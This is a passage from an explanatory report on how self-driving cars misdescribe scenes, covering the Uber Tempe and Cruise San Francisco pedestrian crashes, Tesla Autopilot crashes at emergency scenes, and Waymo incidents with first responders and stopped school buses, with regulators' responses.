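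A staged test helps estimate how often a car will fail in a given kind of encounter, but only under conditions like those in the test. The number of failures per mile also depends on how often the car has such encounters. Suppose that flashing lights cause a car to miss an emergency vehicle in one encounter out of five. If it meets such a vehicle every 1,000 miles, it will miss one every 5,000 miles on average, but if it meets one every 100,000 miles, it will miss one every 500,000.

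The last term can also be small. According to a review cited by Feldman and colleagues, an error in one AI component does not necessarily lead to a collision. The truck with the traffic lights is an example. Radar, a later detection or an attentive driver may prevent harm. Researchers also tend to choose difficult conditions, such as darkness or image pairs known to confuse a network, so the failure rates they measure can be far higher than the average on the road.

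When Feldman and colleagues reported their results to NHTSA, the agency replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency flashing lights. This confirms that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but the agency did not say how often.

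## Crash investigations: two collisions in which the system misdescribed a person

A vehicle's logs can show which description its planner was using in the seconds before a crash. Companies rarely publish these logs, but detailed timelines exist for two collisions with pedestrians, one in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 and one in San Francisco in October 2023. In both cases the car detected the woman several seconds before hitting her. The Tempe car's software got the woman's path wrong before the collision, while the San Francisco car's software got the woman's position wrong after the impact, and the car then dragged her.

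### Tempe: a woman crossing the road, described as traffic in the next lane

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its own automated driving system in the car, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of how the software described the woman.

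The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from a goal typical of that label and from the positions where it had already detected the object. The typical goal of a vehicle or bicycle was to continue along its lane. The software gave an "other" object no goal and assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

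| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
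| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

At a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved about 2 metres sideways between the first detection and the label at 4.2 seconds. A bicycle travelling along a lane hardly moves sideways. But after each change of label, the software had no earlier positions to compare. When it next used her history, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, it had only 0.3 and 0.1 seconds of data. She would have moved about 40 and 14 centimetres in those times, probably too little to outweigh the assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow their lane.

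The result was perceptual aliasing. The software gave a woman walking across the left lane the same description as a cyclist riding along it, although the car should brake for her and can drive on beside the cyclist. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it described her as a stationary object partly in the SUV's lane, and the planner generated a path around her on the right. This would be a reasonable way to pass a box lying in the road, but the woman was walking to the right, into that path. Successive lidar readings contained her movement, but the software lost the distinction when it discarded her history, so the aliasing was in the representation.

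A correct label might have been enough to prevent this. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, but as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians, it could still use their measured speed and direction to predict that they would cross. The NTSB attributes the missing pedestrian label to the lack of a crosswalk, because the design did not account for jaywalking. But the rules described in its report use crosswalks only to predict paths, so it is unclear how the location affected the label. Someone pushing a bicycle also looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, which may explain some of the changes in label.

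Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, whom Uber had trained them to watch for. Those encounters could have alerted engineers to the problem, but more of them would not have changed the rule that discarded an object's history.

In the last 1.2 seconds, the software identified a bicycle directly in the car's path and treated a collision as imminent. The car did not brake immediately because Uber had programmed the system to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, since false alarms could otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system would only sound an alert and slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. If the brakes had reached the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared as quickly as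 Uber's later software allowed, braking at that limit from the start of the second could have reduced the impact speed to roughly 23 miles per hour.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally.

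The operator could have recognised the pedestrian even though the software did not. In a police test at the same spot at night, an officer driving the SUV could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. But the operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down from about 6 seconds before the impact until about 1 second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also replaced its two-person crews with single operators a few months before the crash. Aliasing explains why the software did not recognise the danger sooner, but the crash happened only because several other safeguards also failed.

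After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and put a second person back in the car. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new version labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before that time.

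The test is weak evidence that the changes would work elsewhere, because Uber ran it itself on a crash its engineers already knew about. The new version also included other changes, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history. Uber resumed road testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, and reported no increase in false alarms. That suggests the changes had no serious side effects at low speed, but it does not show that they prevented collisions.

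### San Francisco: a woman under the car, described as a side collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then dragged her forward about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the event from the car's data. Cruise (2024) filed a heavily redacted version of Exponent's analysis with a California regulator, together with a review of the company's conduct by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, recommends assuming that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible. The findings against the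 company are therefore more persuasive than the passages that excuse it.

Before the collision, the software had tracked the woman for about 35 seconds and correctly labelled her as a pedestrian. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths the software predicted for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision. But the software only checked whether either of them would cross the Cruise car's path, so the car did not slow down. This was not aliasing, because the predicted paths distinguished the scene from one in which the Nissan would miss her.

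After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. It sent a braking command 0.25 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her altogether if the software had sent the command 0.78 seconds before the impact, when she landed in the lane. That calculation is hard to reconcile with Exponent's summary, which suggests that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, more than two seconds earlier.

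The car's next action depended on how the software classified the collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the system based its response on the type of road user involved, the location of the impact and the apparent severity. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

The software located the impact using the object's last tracked position. The car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar used for tracking, and only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in view. The software inferred that she was beside the car and recorded a side collision, which called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

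The same description would fit a cyclist who clips the side of the car and falls clear of it. Pulling over can be right then, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. If a person is under the car, any movement can do serious harm. The software chose the same response for both situations because it described them the same way.

The software had the wrong position for the woman, and a longer list of labels would not have helped. After a collision, it treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person, so it already allowed for having hit someone. Exponent therefore concluded that the unstable label had not contributed to the pullover.

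With lidar alone, this would have been close to aliasing at the sensor. But a camera on the car's left side captured the difference, showing the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not label or track them, so the difference was lost when it built its description of the collision. The car also had a recent record of a pedestrian being hit a few feet away and then disappearing from its tracking. Koopman argues that this history alone should have required approval from remote staff before the car moved again.

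Her body resisted the car's movement, and 5.8 seconds after the impact the system detected that the left rear wheel was turning differently from the others. The software still had not recognized that a person was under the car, but it treated the wheel's motion as a fault and stopped the car three seconds later. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

A map error also contributed. The car had first stopped in the outermost lane, where its design allowed it to stay after a side collision. But its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still despite misdescribing the collision. The aliasing would then have done no harm that time and might have gone unnoticed.

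Cruise could have reduced the risk by keeping the car stopped until a remote worker had checked the scene, even if the car could not tell the two situations apart. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane during that check, pulling over immediately makes sense only when the chance that someone is under the car is below about 1 in 10,000. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. According to Cruise's interview notes, one of them recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, although Quinn Emanuel could not verify this account.

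Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. He suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to have its cars move out of the way quickly, but he offers no direct evidence of this.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that Cruise showed officials a video that ended at the first stop, and that the department learned of the second movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to play the full video, probably with connection problems, but had not pointed out the dragging. On either account, a regulator relying on what Cruise said would have missed the dragging, which was the most important part of the failure.

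Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November and updated the part that detects collisions. The company said a car with the update would have stayed still in the same event. Cruise did not explain whether the new software could recognise a person under the car or only stayed still after more kinds of collision. Either change could prevent a repeat, but the aliasing would remain if the car still could not tell that a person was underneath it.

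Cruise installed the update on its supervised test cars, but the update never had a long public trial in driverless service. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operations and none of its driving software remained on public roads (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The public evidence for the fix is therefore Cruise's own statement about what the updated car would have done.

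### How common such failures are

A single well-documented crash can prove that a mechanism is real, however many other cars have the same fault. But both crashes involved particular software versions, and other companies may keep an object's history or detect people under the car differently.

One crash gives only a very rough estimate of how often the fault causes harm. Quinn Emanuel's review describes the San Francisco collision as the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of Cruise driving. For one such event in five million miles, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average runs from one every 0.9 million miles to one every 200 million. This assumes that events are independent and the risk per mile is constant. The range is also likely to be misleading, since the crash drew attention only because it happened.

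Cruise searched past driving data and ran simulations, and estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The estimate uses more evidence than the single crash, but it spans a factor of ten and depends on how well the simulations represented real collisions.

Crash investigations also miss the occasions when aliasing does no harm. NHTSA reported that Cruise had identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. The figures do not show how many conflicts involved aliasing, because NHTSA did not classify the reports by how the software had described the pedestrian.

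## The road record: emergency vehicles and emergency scenes

Between January 2018 and January 2022, Tesla cars running on Autopilot crashed at sixteen emergency or roadworks scenes on American freeways. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that keeps a set distance from the car ahead and steers within the lane while the driver supervises. In each crash, neither the software nor the driver stopped the car in time. Driverless cars that failed at emergency scenes have mostly blocked roads rather than caused collisions.

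### Tesla crashes at emergency scenes

NHTSA opened its first investigation, PE21-020, in August 2021, after eleven reported crashes of this kind. It later added six more and dropped one in Laguna Beach, where the Tesla hit a vehicle that was out of traffic with its lights off. In June 2022 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, which is more detailed and can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the notice of the upgrade, lists 15 injuries and one death. Some of the crashes involved trucks that carry crash cushions to protect road workers, rather than vehicles used by police, fire or ambulance crews.

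In crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 230 metres in that time, and gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared would stop it in 140. Yet in the eleven crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. The cars' sensors detected all eleven drivers' hands on the wheel. Nine of the drivers received no warning to pay attention until the final minute before impact, and four of those received none at all. Hands on the wheel were an unreliable sign of attention in these crashes, but Autopilot relied on them.

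NHTSA then widened its review to 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. According to *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency set aside 489 of them because there was too little data, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit more slowly. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal.

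NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the length of time the hazard was visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them and less than two seconds in eight. In 82 per cent of the 135 crashes where NHTSA could establish how the driver responded, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all.

### Why the software did not stop in time

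There is strong evidence that the drivers failed to prevent the crashes because they were inattentive, but inattention does not explain why Autopilot kept going. NHTSA writes that such crashes happen when a disengaged driver meets a situation that exceeds Autopilot's abilities in, for example, obstacle detection or path planning. The agency does not say which of the two failed in each crash.

One long-standing explanation is that the software filtered out stationary objects as clutter. Radar measures how fast things approach, and a parked fire engine and a sign above the road both approach at the car's own speed. A simple radar cannot measure height well, so a car that braked for every such echo would brake for signs and bridges. If the designers discard those echoes, the fire engine is aliased with the sign rather than with an ordinary lorry.

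This explanation fits crashes into stopped vehicles on fast roads, but probably not all of them. Tesla stopped fitting radar to its most popular models in North America in 2021, and NHTSA found the same crash patterns across every version of Tesla's hardware. Forward collision warnings sounded in most of the sixteen crashes at emergency scenes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. Some part of the software had therefore detected an obstacle, but too late to prevent the impact.

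Glare from the emergency lights is another possible explanation, since the PaniCar experiments showed that flashing lamps can make a detector lose the car beneath them. In a separate inquiry, NHTSA (2026) reviewed crashes of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver assistance system, in conditions that impaired the cameras. In a group of these crashes, the system missed a vehicle ahead, either losing track of it or never detecting it. The excerpted findings concern poor visibility in general, not emergency lights.

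Neither glare nor a police car's paint can explain most of the frontal crashes. The detailed part of NHTSA's analysis, which runs to August 2022, includes 143 frontal crashes. If all sixteen crashes at emergency and roadworks scenes are among these 143, they make up only 11 per cent. In one of the later crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Tesla hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. Emergency vehicles might still be at greater risk than other vehicles that stop in a traffic lane, but nobody has published how often cars on Autopilot encounter either kind.

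Confusing an emergency vehicle with an ordinary car is the weakest explanation of the impacts themselves, because any stopped vehicle in the lane is reason enough to brake. Aliasing could, however, have deprived the car of an early warning. Flashing lights are visible from far away, often before it is clear which lane the vehicle is in, and a human driver slows down on seeing them. Software that does not represent the lights cannot respond until it has determined where the obstacle is. Tesla evidently thought the lights were useful, since in October 2021 NHTSA asked the company about updates meant to improve their detection in low light.

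A track test could separate these explanations. Testers would drive the same car towards a parked fire engine with its lamps lit, the same engine with its lamps off, and a plain lorry of the same size. If the car failed to brake for all three, the problem would be detecting or responding to stationary objects. If it failed only when the lamps were lit, glare would be the likely cause. If it braked for all three at the same distance, it would avoid a collision but would not be using the lamps. NHTSA compared Autopilot with rival systems on the road, but its published summaries include no test of this kind.

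### The recall and the inquiry into whether it worked

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every car with Autopilot it had sold in the United States. A software update was meant to strengthen the warnings to drivers and make it clearer which functions were on. NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with a design that encouraged drivers to trust it. For example, Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched its steering off when the driver overrode it, while rival systems paused and then resumed.

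The recall therefore addressed the drivers' part in the crashes. If the software was also slow to recognise stopped vehicles, stronger warnings would not fix that fault, and drivers would still have to compensate for it.

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed EA22-002 and opened RQ24009, an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update, and says that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that in one NHTSA test with the cabin camera covered, warnings began no differently in updated cars than in older ones.

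By the end of 2025, 98.8 per cent of the recalled Teslas had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't show whether the update works. The inquiry still appears to be open, since NHTSA does not seem to have published a closing notice.

### NHTSA's letter to driverless developers

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter's tone was sharper than NHTSA's at a safety forum a few months earlier, when it spoke of "odd and annoying behaviors", such as stopping in a lane for no apparent reason, though it also mentioned unsafe ones.

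The letter calls the inability to detect and respond to these scenes a "functional insufficiency". In safety engineering, the term means that a system's specification or performance is inadequate even though no part is broken. Aliasing would fit that definition, but so would a poor planning decision made after the car has correctly recognised an ambulance.

NHTSA also denied that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Large fleets meet emergency vehicles regularly, so a shortage of encounters is a poor excuse. Each scene may be unusual in its details, but a driver can recognize a fire crew at work without having seen those details before.

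The letter has little force of its own. As Holland & Knight (2026) point out, it names no company and sets no performance standard. It also lists no dates or places. TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* suggests that the details point to Waymo, which has the largest robotaxi fleet in the country. It cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six emergencies up to March 2026 in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo.

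### What failed at each scene

Waymo has not published its cars' logs from these scenes, so any classification of the incidents has to be inferred from what the cars did. None of the better-documented cases clearly shows a driverless car failing to detect an emergency vehicle at all. More often, the car seems to have detected the vehicles and people around it but not recognized what they were doing.

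The police traffic break of 6 November 2026 is the best candidate for aliasing between an emergency vehicle at work and ordinary traffic. In a traffic break, patrol cars drive slowly across all lanes to hold everyone behind them, usually so crews can clear a hazard farther on. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars conducting one in San Francisco. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that an officer swerved in front of the car to force it to slow down.

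"Slow car ahead, next lane free" describes both a police traffic break and a slow commuter, but it is right to pass only the commuter. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, likewise attributes the incident to a failure to recognise the blockade. A label for lit police lamps might not have prevented it, because a patrol car parked on the shoulder with its lamps lit would receive the same label, and drivers are supposed to pass that car slowly and with room to spare. It is also possible that the software recognised the traffic break and the planner still chose to pass.

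In other incidents the car seems to have missed the meaning of the whole scene:

- In October 2025 a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin, Texas, and backed over a hose. It was still stuck there after the hose had filled with pressurised water, a fire battalion chief told the city council, as The Austin Chronicle reports.
- In late 2025 a Waymo drove through an active police standoff in Los Angeles, one of several run-ins with police that Futurism's *Immovable Object* mentions.
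- In Atlanta a Waymo with a passenger drove past emergency vehicles and into a crime scene. The source is a lawyer who follows cases against the industry, quoted in CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*.

Each of these could be aliasing in the representation. A list of parked vehicles, standing people and free road can describe either a crime scene or a busy kerb, just as Koopman's list of a person, a pole and a stop sign fitted two situations. The car might instead have failed to detect the hose, because a flat hose is thin and low and the car was reversing.

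Austin's police have complained since July 2023 that driverless cars follow traffic lights more reliably than officers' directions. The clearest example came early on 1 March 2026, after a gunman opened fire near a bar on West Sixth Street. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymos stood in a row at a junction with ambulances backing up behind them. Police and firefighters waved the Waymos on for several minutes, but the cars moved only after the responders reached Waymo's remote assistance.

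The cars stood there through several cycles of the traffic light, so they were not simply waiting for a green. The software may have classified the officers as pedestrians in the road. A car should go when an officer in the road beckons it forward, but wait for a pedestrian standing in the same place. The low benchmark scores for police officers make this confusion plausible, but the software may instead have recognised the signals and found no path it rated as safe.

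A few minutes earlier and a short distance away, another Waymo had blocked an ambulance, which became the best-known incident of the year. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a bystander's video in which the car has stopped sideways across the street, partway through a U-turn, with the ambulance behind it. A police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo, climbed in and drove it into a garage. Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance took another route. Austin's emergency medical chief said that crews had reached the shooting within 57 seconds and that the delay to the blocked ambulance had probably made no difference to patients.

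Waymo told CBS News that the car had immediately begun the U-turn to clear the way. If so, its description of the scene already included the need to make way, and the fault lay in carrying out the manoeuvre. This would not be aliasing, and a better emergency-vehicle label would not have helped. Axios describes the car as stuck between two things it was trying to do at once. Koopman told Axios that humans have "an amazing ability to muddle through" new situations, where machine learning does worst.

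A stopped car is only weak evidence that its software interpreted the scene correctly, because a car that stops when its software is uncertain looks the same to a bystander as one that interpreted the scene correctly and found no way out. Stopping is a sensible default for software that cannot tell two situations apart, since it seldom does much harm in ordinary traffic, but it can be the worst choice available on an ambulance's route.

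Two other blockages are too thinly documented to classify. Body camera footage in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) shows that a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building. On 14 September 2026, two months after NHTSA's letter, an empty Waymo in Austin held up a fire engine with flashing lights that was trying to turn into a hotel driveway. *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (AutoSpies, 2026) bases its account on a hotel guest's video. The car may have misclassified the fire engine as an ordinary lorry, or it may have recognised the engine but failed to work out where to move.

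Cruise had this problem before Waymo. San Francisco's fire department complained in 2023 that driverless cars, many of them Cruise's, were getting in the way of its crews. On 17 August that year, a Cruise car with a passenger on board collided with a fire engine answering a call. Cruise said that its car had identified the siren and the engine but had trouble predicting the engine's path, because the engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get round a red light. By that account, the car had detected that the engine was on a call, and the failure was in prediction, as in Cruise's collision with the bus.

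### What followed the July meetings

NHTSA had promised to meet the developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, but it does not appear to have published what they proposed. On 30 July it announced measures that mostly made driverless cars easier to deploy, including permission for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to put up to 2,500 vehicles a year into commercial service for two years.

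The package also opened a public docket to update federal guidance on driverless cars, including guidance on emergency responders. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that, after the letter, legislators introduced a bill to require emergency hotlines, geofencing (map boundaries that keep a fleet out of an area) and enforceable performance standards. In September, NACTO, an association of city transport departments, pressed the same concerns in its published comments, *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026).

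None of this yet requires companies to do anything new at an emergency scene. NHTSA is funding a three-year partnership to develop a national performance standard, so a binding test is probably some way off. Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026) explains that the federal strategy of 3 September creates no new obligations either. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the agency would use its enforcement powers if the problems continued, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026).

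The firmest response came from California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Two incidents led to the order: the traffic break, and one on 5 November in which three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The department based its finding of an "imminent hazard" on the construction zones, but CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that before the cars can return, Waymo must also show that they can detect and respond to emergency vehicles.

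Waymo had already tried to stop its cars from entering construction zones. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), it paused freeway rides in May after similar intrusions, recalled almost 3,900 cars in June, and resumed the rides in July. Potter reports that the recall filing described more than a dozen intrusions. In November, four months after the rides resumed, three cars made the same kind of mistake on one day. An update that teaches the software to recognise the closures in past incidents may not cover the next arrangement of cones and signs. But without the logs, we can't tell whether the software missed the November closure or detected it and drove on.

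### How a safe average can hide the pattern

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. According to Potter, the company reports 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers across all its driverless miles. Adie Tomer of the Brookings Institution told The Texas Tribune (2026) that driverless cars already have a much lower fatality rate than human drivers. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, accepts that driverless cars are safer overall but adds that they often "can't understand context".

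The Texas Tribune also contrasts the 230 problems Austin had logged since 2023 with the small number of collisions. Travis County, which includes most of Austin, had 15,872 crashes in 2024. The city recorded two that involved a driverless car, and federal figures show fewer than two dozen. Driverless cars drove only a small share of the county's miles, so Waymo's per-mile comparison is better evidence than these counts.

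Both the crash record and the pattern at emergency scenes can be real, because emergency scenes are a small part of all driving. Let h be the rate of injury crashes per mile for human drivers, and suppose that it is the same everywhere. With 82 per cent fewer crashes, the driverless fleet has an average rate of 0.18h. Now suppose that one mile in a thousand passes through an emergency scene and that the fleet is ten times as dangerous there as a human driver. If r is its rate on all other roads, then

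0.18h = 0.999 × r + 0.001 × 10h,

so r is about 0.17h. Even if the fleet never had another injury crash at an emergency scene, its advantage over human drivers would grow only from 82 to 83 per cent. The figures for emergency scenes are invented, but the average would hardly change for any similar ones.

Crash rates also don't measure the main harm, delay to emergency crews. No death from such a delay appears in the 2026 incidents described here. Comparing the delays with the injuries that Waymo's cars prevent would require estimates of how long the cars delay crews and how those delays affect patients. A large reduction in ordinary crashes could well outweigh a few short delays. That would justify keeping the cars on the road, but it would not make the delays acceptable if the company can prevent them.

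Identical software adds a risk that a per-car average doesn't measure. When one human driver misreads an officer's signal, the next may understand it, but cars with the same software are likely to misread it together, as the row of Waymos in Austin suggests. If five drivers each have a one in ten chance of failing to move, all five will fail once in 100,000 occasions if their errors are independent, but once in ten if they always fail or succeed together.

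### What companies do not have to report

Federal reporting rules focus on crashes. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* (2026) includes a report on a Waymo that hit a fire hydrant in New Orleans while a test driver was steering. Waymo filed the report because the driver went to hospital with minor injuries. A driverless car that delays an ambulance for three minutes without hitting anything would not meet that condition.

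Even crash reports can omit details that outsiders need. The New Orleans report does not give the exact date or the street. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted parts of its filing on that crash, which happened in Missouri. NHTSA found that Tesla itself did not know of every crash on Autopilot, because its cars mostly send data after an airbag or a similar device has fired. Airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that American police record.

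Austin's public list of incidents partly fills the gap for one city. It had grown to 248 entries by the end of April 2026, but the city compiles it from submissions that nobody independently verifies. Waymo declined to attend a council hearing on the subject that month, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026). The company said it had already given officials a detailed account of the March shooting, including lessons learned, but that account is confidential. It may well show whether the cars recognised the ambulance and the officers' signals.

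The largest gap in the record is the number of encounters that went well. Suppose the six cases in TechCrunch's count were the only serious failures in the period. Waymo's cars would have failed once in 1,000 encounters if they had met 6,000 emergency vehicles on a call, and once in 100,000 if they had met 600,000. Waymo could probably estimate the number of encounters from its own recordings, as long as its software had labelled those vehicles as emergency vehicles. A fair comparison with human drivers would also need the rate at which they block ambulances, and no agency seems to collect that either.

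## The road record: stopped school buses

A school bus has the same size, shape and colour whether it is waiting in traffic or letting children off, and it is standing still in both cases. The difference is that when children are getting off, its red lights flash and its stop arm, a small stop sign, swings out from the driver's side. A driver may pass the waiting bus but must stop for the one letting children off and stay stopped. All 50 US states have such a law, according to NHTSA as cited in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). As with a police car's lamps, a self-driving car has to rely mostly on its cameras to tell the difference.

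The signals also warn of people the car's sensors can't detect. A bus hides anyone walking close in front of it or behind it, so the car's readings can be the same whether or not a child is about to step out. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars could still detect and avoid people while driving past a stopped bus, but that only helps once the person is in view. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, leaving her with minor injuries. According to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Waymo said that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6. Waymo also said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. A child stepping out from behind a school bus would leave a car just as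 little time.

### From one video to a recall

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and had extended its stop arm and its crossing control arm, a bar that keeps children from walking too close to the front bumper. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a video in which the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove down the bus's left side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

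In Austin, the school district's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. On 20 November, the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed 19 buses since the school year began, about 1.5 a week. Their letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), describes one car that drove on moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, but Waymo refused.

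Four days later Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had paused its cars, had a fix, or planned a recall. Waymo had already installed new software on the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, with that update as the official remedy.

The district complained that five of the 19 passings came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that updates were in place. These five are poor evidence against the update because all five cars may have been running the old software. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the last of the 19 was on 14 November, when Waymo was still installing the new version. Passings after 17 November are a fairer test of the update.

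### Why the cars drove on

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that was stopping or had stopped for a loading bus as being in the bus's way, and drove the car on to clear the path.

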